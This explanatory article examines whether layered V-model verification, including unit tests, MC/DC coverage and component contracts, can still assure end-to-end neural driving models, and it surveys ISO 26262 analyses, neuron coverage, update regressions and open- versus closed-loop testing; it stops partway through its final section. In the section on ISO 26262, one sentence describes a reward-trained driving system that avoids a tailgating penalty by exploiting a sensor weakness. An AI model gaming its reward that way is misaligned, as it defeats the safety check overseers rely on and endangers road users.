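# Whether modular verification can survive end-to-end learned models

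## What is testing in layers, and what does it assume about software?

Layered verification, or modular verification, means checking software in stages. Engineers test the small pieces of a program on their own, then groups of pieces, then the complete system, and at each stage they compare the results with the requirements they wrote for that stage. Makers of aircraft, cars, spacecraft and medical devices work this way because faults in their software can kill people, and because nobody can run a large program on every input it might receive.

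Some driving systems now use a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering or braking commands. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing out the steps in between. Such an end-to-end model may have no smaller parts with their own requirements, so the early stages of testing would have nothing to test. How much of layered verification still works for these models depends on what the method assumes about software, and those assumptions are easiest to see in a hand-designed system.

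### One requirement, many tests

Take a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle in its lane. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road, and its brakes slow it by 8 m/s². The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 m. If half a second passes between detecting the obstacle and braking, the car covers another 10 m. The system requirement is therefore that a car at 20 m/s comes to rest within 35 m of the point where it detects the obstacle. (A real design would add a margin.)

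The designers split this into requirements that separate teams can meet. The detector has to report any obstacle in the lane by the time it is 35 m away, the decision software has to turn that report into braking within 0.5 s, and the brakes have to deliver 8 m/s². If one part falls short, another has to make up the difference. Worn brakes that manage only 7 m/s² need 28.6 m to stop, so either the detector has to reach almost 39 m or the delay has to shrink to about 0.32 s.

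Each subsystem splits further, down to units. A unit is the smallest piece of software that has its own specification (a statement of what it must do for every input it may receive) and that a tester can run alone. For example, one unit in the decision software might compute stopping distance from speed. The tester enters 0, 10 and 20 m/s and checks that the unit returns 0, 11.25 and 35 m, then enters a negative speed and checks that the unit rejects it. The test needs no camera, car or road. In a subsystem test, the units of the decision software run together, and the tester feeds in a stream of detector reports and measures when the software issues the brake command.

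Integration tests combine parts that have each passed alone, mainly to find faults at the interface, the defined data that one component passes to another. Suppose the detector gives distances in feet and the decision software reads them as metres. The software then reads an obstacle 35 m away as 115 m away, and if it is meant to brake at 35 m, it waits until the obstacle is less than 11 m away. Both teams' own tests would have passed. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a mix-up of metric and imperial units. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts that loss and 54 other software incidents from 1962 to 2023 by cause. The system test comes last and uses the whole car, which a driver takes towards a dummy obstacle on a closed track.

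Engineers draw the sequence as a letter V and call it the V-model. Time runs from left to right. The US Federal Highway Administration, FHWA, describes the left side as "decomposition", from broad needs down to detailed design, and the right side as "recomposition", from single modules back up to the complete system. Building the system is the point at the bottom. In *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, a guide for road-technology projects, a written plan links each design stage to the test stage at the same height:

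| Design stage | Test stage | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | System validation | The car protects the people its buyers had in mind |
| System requirements | System verification | From 20 m/s, the car stops within 35 m |
| High-level design | Subsystem verification | Detection at 35 m, braking within 0.5 s, 8 m/s² |
| Detailed design | Unit test | The distance unit returns 35 m for 20 m/s |

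Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it does what people need it for. A car that stops in 34 m passes verification even if nobody thought to require that the detector work at dusk.

Other fields divide testing into slightly different levels. ASTQB's *Test Levels and Test Types*, part of a course for professional testers, lists five, from component testing to acceptance testing; in sequential projects, the conditions for finishing one level are often among the conditions for starting the next. For cars, Part 6 of the functional safety standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers software architecture, unit design, unit verification, integration and testing of the embedded software. ISO confirmed that text in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

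The lower tests help engineers find the cause when a higher one fails. If the car on the track takes 40 m to stop, they can time the decision software, measure the brakes and check the detector's range, then compare each result with its expected value.

### How much testing is enough?

A passed test shows that the software worked on one input, so testers also want to measure how thorough a whole set of tests is. For critical aircraft software they use structural coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how this worked under DO-178B, which was then the main guidance for getting airborne software approved in the United States and has since been replaced by DO-178C. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then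 measure which code those tests ran. Code that no test reached may mean that the tests were inadequate, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains a function nobody asked for.

The weakest measure is statement coverage, which requires every statement to run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which a single test runs every statement but cannot reveal that a programmer typed "or" instead of "and". DO-178B required a much stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical class of aircraft software.

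A decision in the braking software can show what MC/DC involves. The car should brake if the function is switched on (A) and either the camera (B) or the radar (C) reports an obstacle within 35 m. Three conditions that can each be true or false give 2³ = 8 combinations, and exhaustive testing would run all eight. MC/DC is complete when, for each condition, the tests show that this condition can change the outcome independently of the others. Four tests are enough:

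| Test | A: switched on | B: camera | C: radar | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The two outcomes differ in each pair.

MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small with three inputs, but it grows quickly. Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft code from 1995 that included decisions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 separate inputs, testing every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

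Full coverage does not prove that code is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests in the table still give the right answers, and MC/DC is complete for the faulty code too, but the car now brakes on a radar report even when the function is switched off. A tester who started from the requirement "never brake while switched off" would probably have tried the radar as well as the camera, and found the fault. This is why Hayhurst and colleagues treat coverage as a complement to tests based on requirements, not a substitute. They also explain that engineers rely on coverage so heavily because no one had found an objective test measure of software quality, and the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for programs.

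### From tested parts to a claim about the car

Good results for the three subsystems don't by themselves show that the car will stop. To draw a conclusion about the whole car from those results, engineers can give each component a contract, which is a promise about its output (the guarantee) under stated conditions on its input (the assumption). The contracts for the braking car might be as follows.

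- The detector assumes clear daylight and an obstacle at least the size of a small child. It guarantees a report by the time the obstacle is 35 m away.
- The decision software assumes such a report and a speed of at most 20 m/s. It guarantees braking within 0.5 s, when at least 25 m remain.
- The brakes assume the command, a dry road and a speed of at most 20 m/s. They guarantee a standstill within 25 m.

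Each guarantee supplies something that the next contract assumes, so the car stops in time, and the argument doesn't require knowing how the detector works inside. Formal assume-guarantee rules turn chains of this kind into mathematical proofs. No component guarantees daylight, a dry road or the speed limit, so the claim about the whole car has to assume them. These assumptions belong to the car's operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which its makers intend it to work. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 4 m/s², it needs 60 m to stop, and the argument no longer applies.

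Contracts also save work when a part changes. If a supplier delivers a new camera and the new detector meets the old contract, the earlier results for the decision software and the brakes remain valid. The engineers repeat the detector's own tests, the integration tests around it and some runs of the whole car.

### Four assumptions, and how ordinary software breaks them

The braking argument depends on four assumptions about the software:

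1. The system divides into stable parts. The detector, the decision software and the brakes are distinct things, and they will still be the same things after the next update.
2. Engineers can specify each part, which means writing down what it must do for every input it may receive.
3. A change stays local. Work on the detector does not alter what the brakes do.
4. Results about the parts combine into a result about the whole.

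None of these assumptions holds perfectly even for hand-written programs. Specification probably has the worst record. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, and counted 87 safety-related ones in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. These arose most often from the requirements. In Prokop's more recent collection of 55 incidents, 40% involved missing code, because nobody had foreseen the situation or written the requirement, while only 16% came from ordinary programming errors. Prokop's team made these judgements in hindsight and calls some of them subjective, so the gap between the shares matters more than the exact figures. One incident involved the F-22 fighter, whose software had a fault that appeared when the aircraft reached the international date line on its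 first deployment in 2007. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line beforehand, and thinks a test under realistic flight conditions was more likely to find the fault. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, add that engineers of complex embedded systems continue to discover requirements after the system is in use.

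The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example of a change in one part of a system causing a failure in another. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the launcher veered off its path and broke up, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Its inertial reference system, which supplied guidance and attitude data, contained a function reused from Ariane 4. As BTW Media retells the board's findings, the software tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The conversion failed, and both inertial units, being identical, shut down about one data cycle apart. The function had worked on Ariane 4, but the rocket had changed, and the inertial system's specification did not include the new trajectory.

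In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blamed the lack of a contract. The component did not state the range of values it assumed, so nobody could check that range against the new rocket. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include closed-loop tests of the complete system, in which the system's actions affect its later inputs, with as much real equipment as technically feasible. Before the flight, the engineers had used simulated outputs instead of the real inertial units. A contract would have exposed this fault with little effort, and a full test might have exposed it even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

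Composition fails when behaviour emerges from how the parts interact. Prokop's list includes the Mars Polar Lander of 1999, whose software mistook a sensor signal for a touchdown and shut off the landing engine too early. Multiplying failure rates is also risky, because the result is valid only if the failures are independent. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, multiplication gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same one. In an experiment Prokop recounts, Brilliant and colleagues found that several programs written from the same specification failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

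The modules can be less separate than the diagram suggests. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of driving systems, Kapse (2026) observes that modules often need to interact differently in different traffic situations, which undermines the modularity. Kapse also notes that a small error, such as a misread traffic light, can pass from one module to the next and lead to a collision.

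Engineers kept testing in layers despite these problems, and they had a fairly good reason. When a program is divided into parts, they can usually trace a broken assumption to one part and repair it there. After the Ariane 5 failure, investigators could identify the one conversion in one function that had failed and the condition missing from the specification.

### Training, weights and three architectures

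A learned component gets its behaviour from training on examples, and nobody writes the rule that connects its input to its output. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers feed in an example, compare the output with the one they wanted, and let an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a large collection of examples. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for showing that learned components are safe enough to use, describes the data as encoding the requirements that engineers want the model to embody. After training, engineers test the model on data they kept apart from the training examples, and if it makes too many errors, they get more data or train it again.

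How much this disrupts layered verification depends on how much of the system the training covers. Three architectures show the range. In the first, a programmed hierarchy, people decide what the parts are and what passes between them, as in the braking car. The detector may well be a neural network, but its makers train and test it only on detection.

A jointly trained stack is a chain of learned components that engineers train together for the final task. Its intermediate outputs are visible, so an engineer can still read where the detector places an obstacle, but the components have adapted to each other. For example, if the detector always reports distances 3 m too short, joint training can compensate by setting the decision component to brake at a reading of 32 m, when the obstacle is really 35 m away. If engineers then replace the detector with one that reports distances correctly,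 the car brakes 3 m too late, even though the new detector is better by its own specification.

A monolithic model turns the raw image directly into a command, with no intermediate outputs to inspect. Industry has widely adopted the modular design, according to Kapse, but end-to-end driving has also reached customers' cars. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving as relying on an end-to-end strategy with camera data.

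The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a vehicle on public roads with a tiny neural network. A later project called DAVE drove a model car through a junk-filled alley, but crashed about every 20 m in complex surroundings. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), from the chip company NVIDIA, made the approach well known. It describes a network trained to turn the image from one front camera directly into a steering command. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters, and the team had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016.

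For each image, the training system compared the network's steering command with the human driver's and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference. Good human driving contains few examples of a car in the wrong place, so a network trained on it alone would slowly drift off the road. The team therefore mounted two extra cameras, to the left and right, and shifted and rotated images by computer. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

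The tests measured the performance of the network as a whole. In simulation, a program warped recorded video to show what the camera would have filmed if the network had been steering, and counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each intervention counted as six seconds of human steering, so ten of them in 600 seconds gave a score of 90%. On the road, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered ten miles of a divided highway without an intervention. These were striking results for a first attempt with so little data, but 98% still leaves 72 seconds of human steering in every hour, and the score does not show which function inside the network fell short.

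The nine layers of this network are stages of arithmetic, unrelated to the layers of layered verification. Bojarski and colleagues designed the earlier ones to extract features from the image and the last three to act as a steering controller, but they write that after end-to-end training "it is not possible to make a clean break" between the two jobs. When the team displayed the activity of the first layers for a picture of an unpaved road, the outline of the road appeared, although nobody had trained the network to find road edges. That outline is still far from being an interface, because it has no specification and no contract fixes what the later layers may assume about it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) uses this network as its example of software that lacks the unit level on which the car standard relies.

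NVIDIA's team continued the work, and one question in a later account of it, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), is whether an end-to-end approach can scale to production. Bojarski and colleagues had already named one obstacle in 2016, when they listed methods to verify the network's robustness as work still to be done.

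## Which checks stop applying when one learned model replaces the layers?

In a detailed early analysis from 2017, Salay and colleagues examined which requirements of ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, still make sense for software that learns its behaviour from training. They found five areas where learned software needs different treatment.

Two of the five areas, hazards and faults, look manageable. Learned systems can create new hazards. A driver may stop watching the road because the automation seems more capable than it is, or a system trained with rewards may avoid the penalty for tailgating by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close the next car is. Learned systems can also contain new kinds of fault, such as a flaw in the training data, but these show up as wrong outputs for some inputs, as most ordinary software faults do, so the standard's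 failure analysis still applies. The other three areas (required techniques, specification and architecture) cause more trouble for layered verification.

### What remains of the required techniques?

The software part of ISO 26262 specifies 75 development techniques. Of these, 34 apply to units and the other 41 to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues sorted the unit-level techniques by whether engineers could still use them on a learned component:

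| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | Boundary values: try inputs at the edges of the permitted range |
| Usable after adaptation | Walk-through: reviewers go through the code step by step |
| Not applicable | Never use one variable name for several purposes |

About 40% of the unit-level techniques (roughly 14 of 34) fell into the last category. Most of the directly usable ones are black-box techniques, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter how the component works inside. A few others also still apply, such as fault injection, in which engineers cut a network's connections or change its weights at random and watch how the rest of the system responds.

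The 40% figure does not measure lost safety. For example, a rule about variable names prevents a mistake that a network cannot contain, so dropping the rule does not make the network less safe. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software clearer to reviewers, instead of prescribing details that apply only to code written by programmers.

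The figure is too optimistic for an end-to-end model, though, because it is based on the assumption that people still program the architecture and use learning only inside units. If one model covers everything from camera to steering, the 41 architectural techniques are also in doubt, and the analysis includes no count for that case. The black-box techniques could still be used on the whole model, but applying them at unit level requires a unit to run and a specification to compare it with.

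### Can a training set serve as a specification?

The left side of the V-model assumes that engineers specify each component fully and can check each refinement against the level above it. Salay and colleagues argue that a training set cannot replace this specification because it contains only some of the inputs the component will receive. Training cannot replace verification either, because good results on the examples used to fit the model are little evidence of how it will handle other inputs.

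Suppose a detector's training images show pedestrians only at 10 m and 30 m. A written requirement to report every pedestrian within 35 m also covers those at 20 m, but a model could agree with every training image and still miss everyone at that distance. A real network would probably handle the distances in between, but this is a prediction about how training turns out, and nobody can look it up in the data.

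Written specifications have gaps too, and missing requirements were behind many of the failures in Prokop's collection. Salay's team also concedes that engineers can specify a good deal around a learned component. They can require it to identify pedestrians and trace that requirement to a hazard, and they can write requirements for the data, such as a minimum share of night scenes. Ashmore and colleagues add that the verification data may include cases developers chose for a particular verification aim. So the argument holds in a narrower form. Engineers can state what the component is for and what the data should contain, but they have no document that gives the correct output for each input.

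*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formalizes the usual replacement for these checks. The specification becomes a set of evaluation data, a list of measures such as accuracy or response time, and a threshold for each measure. A gate accepts a new version if the version appears to meet every threshold. The gate can be wrong because it works from a sample, so Alenezi calls it sound at level δ if the chance of accepting an unacceptable version is at most δ.

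This is workable, but it guarantees less than a unit's specification does. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians meets a 99% threshold even if the people it misses are all wheelchair users. Engineers can test detection of wheelchair users separately, but only if they anticipate the problem.

Some functions may be impossible to specify completely. Salay and colleagues take this point from Spanfelner and colleagues and illustrate it with pedestrian recognition. Rules only partly define such human categories, and people also rely on examples. A rule that pedestrians are upright figures with two legs would exclude a toddler in a pushchair and a driver kneeling to change a tyre. Partial specifications can still help. If a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the software can discard any taller object it has labelled a pedestrian.

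The point is convincing for perception, but the difficulty comes from the task, so a programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would face it too. The architecture affects how much of the system has this difficulty. In the braking car with three subsystems, the decision software and the brakes have full specifications, and only the detector lacks one. If a single model turns camera input into brake commands, engineers can no longer test the specifiable part of the job separately.

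### Does the unit level disappear?

Dividing a system into components helps assessors understand it and lets them combine results about the parts. Salay and colleagues argue that end-to-end learning removes the unit level in the conventional sense, because it leaves nothing that engineers could develop independently of the architecture. They add that any units researchers might find inside the trained network emerge during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the model on slightly different data.

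Many different sets of weights have similarly low error, so two training runs can produce networks that behave alike but differ greatly inside, even with the same data. A test report on "the part that finds the lane" might therefore describe a part that the retrained network doesn't have.

The 2017 analysis therefore concludes that ISO 26262 should allow machine learning only at the component level and should not encourage end-to-end use. It adds that an end-to-end system sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture.

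Several steps in this argument are open to question. The analysis does not measure how much internal structure changes on retraining, though work on extracting modules from networks could test this. Also, a model does not change unless someone retrains it, so instability mainly affects the reuse of old evidence after an update. The rule is also hard to apply, because a developer could call a whole driving network one "component". The standard limits the size of components to prevent this, but the team admits that it is hard to judge how complex a learned component is.

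A conflict between end-to-end learning and the standard's assumptions shows that assessors cannot use their usual method, not that the car is less safe. If individual techniques should be judged by whether they achieve their purpose, so should the architecture, and assessors should ask whether other evidence can serve the same purpose as decomposition. Nobody had such evidence ready in 2017, so the recommendation was reasonably cautious. Standards bodies have since written rules specifically for learned components, but the gap did not close quickly. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) matched newer methods to the stages of the V-model but left out end-to-end systems. They explained that people can tell what each component of a modular system is responsible for, and that modular designs were more common.

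*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists five ways autonomous vehicles strain the V-model. Four of them would apply even to a car programmed entirely by hand. No driver is there to correct a failure, the vehicle has to stay under control even after a part fails, and the requirements are complex. Some algorithms are also non-deterministic, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time, which makes a pass weaker evidence and a fault harder to reproduce. The fifth is the use of algorithms that learn from examples.

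Koopman and Wagner warn against giving up the V-model's link between tests and documents for a cycle of testing the complete vehicle, patching whatever fails and testing again. An end-to-end model still has the documents at the top of the V but lacks those for subsystems and units, which pushes its developers towards that cycle. Koopman and Wagner's follow-up paper, *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018), proposed building observability points into the architecture of learned systems. Testers could then check that a vehicle passes a test for the right reason, for instance that it stopped because it detected the pedestrian and not because of a nearby shadow.

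### Counting neurons instead of statements

Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network if testers compute it in the usual way. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems tested. Every image passes through all of a network's code, which mainly multiplies and adds numbers using the weights that hold the learned behaviour.

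Pei's team therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small calculating elements in a network. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the formula for neuron coverage with a network of six neurons. At a threshold of 0, four neurons are active and coverage is 67%. With the same test and network but a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron is active and coverage falls to 17%.

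The random inputs that ran all the code activated less than 10% of the neurons, so neuron coverage at least left room for improvement. DeepXplore changes an existing image step by step to activate more neurons and make several networks built for the same job disagree. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, it found thousands of errors. In one case, a steering network based on NVIDIA's design correctly turned left on the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

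DeepXplore clearly finds errors, but it is much less clear that neuron coverage helps it do so. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the discovery of faults in high-coverage testing mainly to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool the network. These inputs occur throughout the space that the coverage measures divide up. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that further errors appeared after coverage was complete. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found little connection between several coverage measures and a network's resistance to perturbed inputs.

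Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, two of which predicted steering angles, and deliberately increased neuron coverage. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects found, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team counted successful adversarial attacks as defects, which covers only some of what can go wrong on a road, and it does not call neuron coverage useless. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also found coverage a poor indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an earlier finding that coverage-driven testing worked less well than a direct,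 gradient-based search for errors.

One attempt at a better measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers had suggested updating the value only when it rises, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the result is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if the ±10 tests run first. In experiments, Kim's team found that the order could lower the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

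Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage also has critics. In aircraft software, though, engineers can compare code that no test reached with the requirements. They cannot do this with an inactive neuron because no requirement refers to it, and a better coverage formula would not change that.

### Testing without a known right answer

A tester also needs an oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is correct. For the unit that computes stopping distance, the oracle is a formula. No formula gives the correct steering angle for a camera image of a wet roundabout. People can label images by hand, but labelling is expensive, and two good drivers might choose slightly different angles.

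In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) examined the tests in 11 open-source projects. They describe a common practice called oracle approximation, in which a test passes if the result is close enough to the expected value. This tolerance handles rounding and randomness, but someone still has to supply the expected value, which is harder.

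DeepXplore avoids this by comparing networks with one another. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls such a comparison a pseudo-oracle, a technique testers had already used successfully on ordinary software. The comparison misses any error that all the networks share. Networks trained on similar data may well share errors, just as independently written programs failed on the same inputs in the experiment by Brilliant and colleagues.

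Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs instead of a single output. Suppose a network steers 5° to the left for one image. The tester may not know whether 5° is correct, but can expect nearly the same angle, say within 1°, if the image is slightly darker. If the network steers 8° to the right for the darker image, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong without labelling either image. Testers can also mirror an image of a plain, empty road and expect the same angle in the opposite direction. In their summary of earlier work, Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two such tools for driving. DeepTest applies geometric changes to road images, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. DeepRoad's scenes exposed new faulty behaviour.

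These tests need no units, so they work on an end-to-end model, and each relation serves as a small piece of specification. But they only partly avoid the oracle problem. A network that always steers straight ahead would pass both the darkening test and the mirror test. Testers also have to choose relations that are true. For example, snow should change a car's speed much more than its steering. NVIDIA's sideways-shifted training images required a different steering command, so a tester who expected the same angle would have reported correct behaviour as a fault.

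### What can an update break?

Inside an end-to-end model, engineers have no contracts to limit how much they must retest after a change. Sculley and colleagues, writing about maintaining machine learning systems at Google, summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". Alenezi cites their work together with a study of software teams at Microsoft, which found that learned components are entangled in ways that prevent modular decomposition.

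A programmer may fix a mix-up of feet and metres by changing one line. If a network brakes too late on wet roads, its developers typically add images of wet roads and retrain it. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, including weights that also affect braking on dry roads. Most outputs may stay nearly the same, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will change.

Even retraining on the same data can change behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test score do not single out one model. Suppose two training runs produce networks that both score 96% on held-out images, but one follows the painted edge of the road and the other follows the contrast between dark asphalt and grass. If every test image shows both cues, the score cannot distinguish the networks, yet they could behave very differently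 on a pale concrete road. Using stress tests, D'Amour's team found differences of this kind between models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. These differences did not show up in the ordinary test score.

A lower error count can also hide new errors. Suppose an old and a new model run on the same 10,000 tests. The old one makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400. If 300 of the errors are the same, the new model makes 100 errors that the old one didn't.

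| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,400 | 100 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 200 errors and introduced 100. Researchers call each new error a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of formerly correct answers that became wrong, here 100 out of 9,500, or about 1.1%. The totals alone, 500 errors before and 400 after, are consistent with any number of new errors from 0 to 400. If the 200 fixed cases involve jerky steering and the 100 new ones involve pedestrians at dusk, the updated model is more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors.

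Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in real updates of language models. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the score on 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 29.3%. The net gain implies that about 430 other answers changed from wrong to right.

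Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to choose an option without working through the question. On school-level maths problems, where the old Qwen model was already right about nine times in ten, the update lost only 2.6% of the correct answers. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of them drove a car, so the percentages are only weak evidence about driving. They do show that net change can be much smaller than gross change in practice.

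Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs for predicting which answers an update will spoil, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs. None worked best across all tasks and updates. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a spoiled answer above an unspoiled one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. The score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 without knowledge of which questions those were, and that knowledge is often unavailable in real use.

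They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This brought a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they report, because the old model gets some of those questions wrong that the new one gets right.

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the main methods. One is distillation, in which developers train the new model partly to reproduce the old model's outputs. Others are combining several models into an ensemble and training the new model under a limit on its negative flip rate. These methods leave the new model less room to improve, because it must stay close to its predecessor. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that learn additional categories, which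 protects the old categories but may leave the model underfitted on the new ones. With any of these methods, developers can confirm a low flip rate only on the inputs they have tested.

That leaves regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after every change. In driving, according to *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020), developers commonly keep a suite of difficult scenarios that the vehicle has to pass after each update, but the suite misses any failure not already in it. For an end-to-end model, developers also have to run the whole suite, since no contract shows which scenarios a change could affect. If they build the suite mainly from past failures, it will tend to miss negative flips, which are new failures in situations that the old model handled correctly.

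## Do tests of single parts or skills predict how the whole system behaves?

An end-to-end driving model has no units with their own specifications, but its developers can still run tests that cover less than a complete drive. They can compare its outputs with a recording one image at a time, score a learned detector separately if the system has one, or test one driving situation at a time. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are useful as evidence of safety only if systems that do well on them also drive well. Researchers have been checking whether they do since at least 2018.

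### Accurate answers and bad driving

The cheapest method is an open-loop test, which compares a model's outputs with recorded data. Cameras record a trip while a person drives, and the tester later runs the model on each image to see how it would steer. The model's output doesn't affect the next image, because the person has already driven the route. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a real or simulated car, so its actions change what the cameras show next.

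In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues compared the two methods on 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks differed in size, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. Each network attempted 25 trips through a town with traffic, and the team compared the share of trips it completed with the network's average squared steering error on recorded driving.

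In a town and weather that the networks had not trained on, the correlation between steering error and success had a strength of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). The team had left out the half of the models with the largest errors, which probably weakened the correlation, but developers usually have to choose among the better models anyway.

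Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one. The crashes typically happened because the network turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. One large error in a bend can cause a crash but hardly changes an average over thousands of images.

These tests became more informative when Codevilla and colleagues added images from two extra cameras, pointing 30° to the left and right, which raised the correlation to 0.77. A different error measure, which checked only whether the network would go left, right or straight on, also helped, giving a correlation of 0.65 even with a single camera.

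In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues looked at individual scenarios instead of averages. They ran two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, through 50 randomly generated scenarios in a commercial simulator. A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

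| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed open-loop only | 22 | 17 |
| Passed closed-loop only | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

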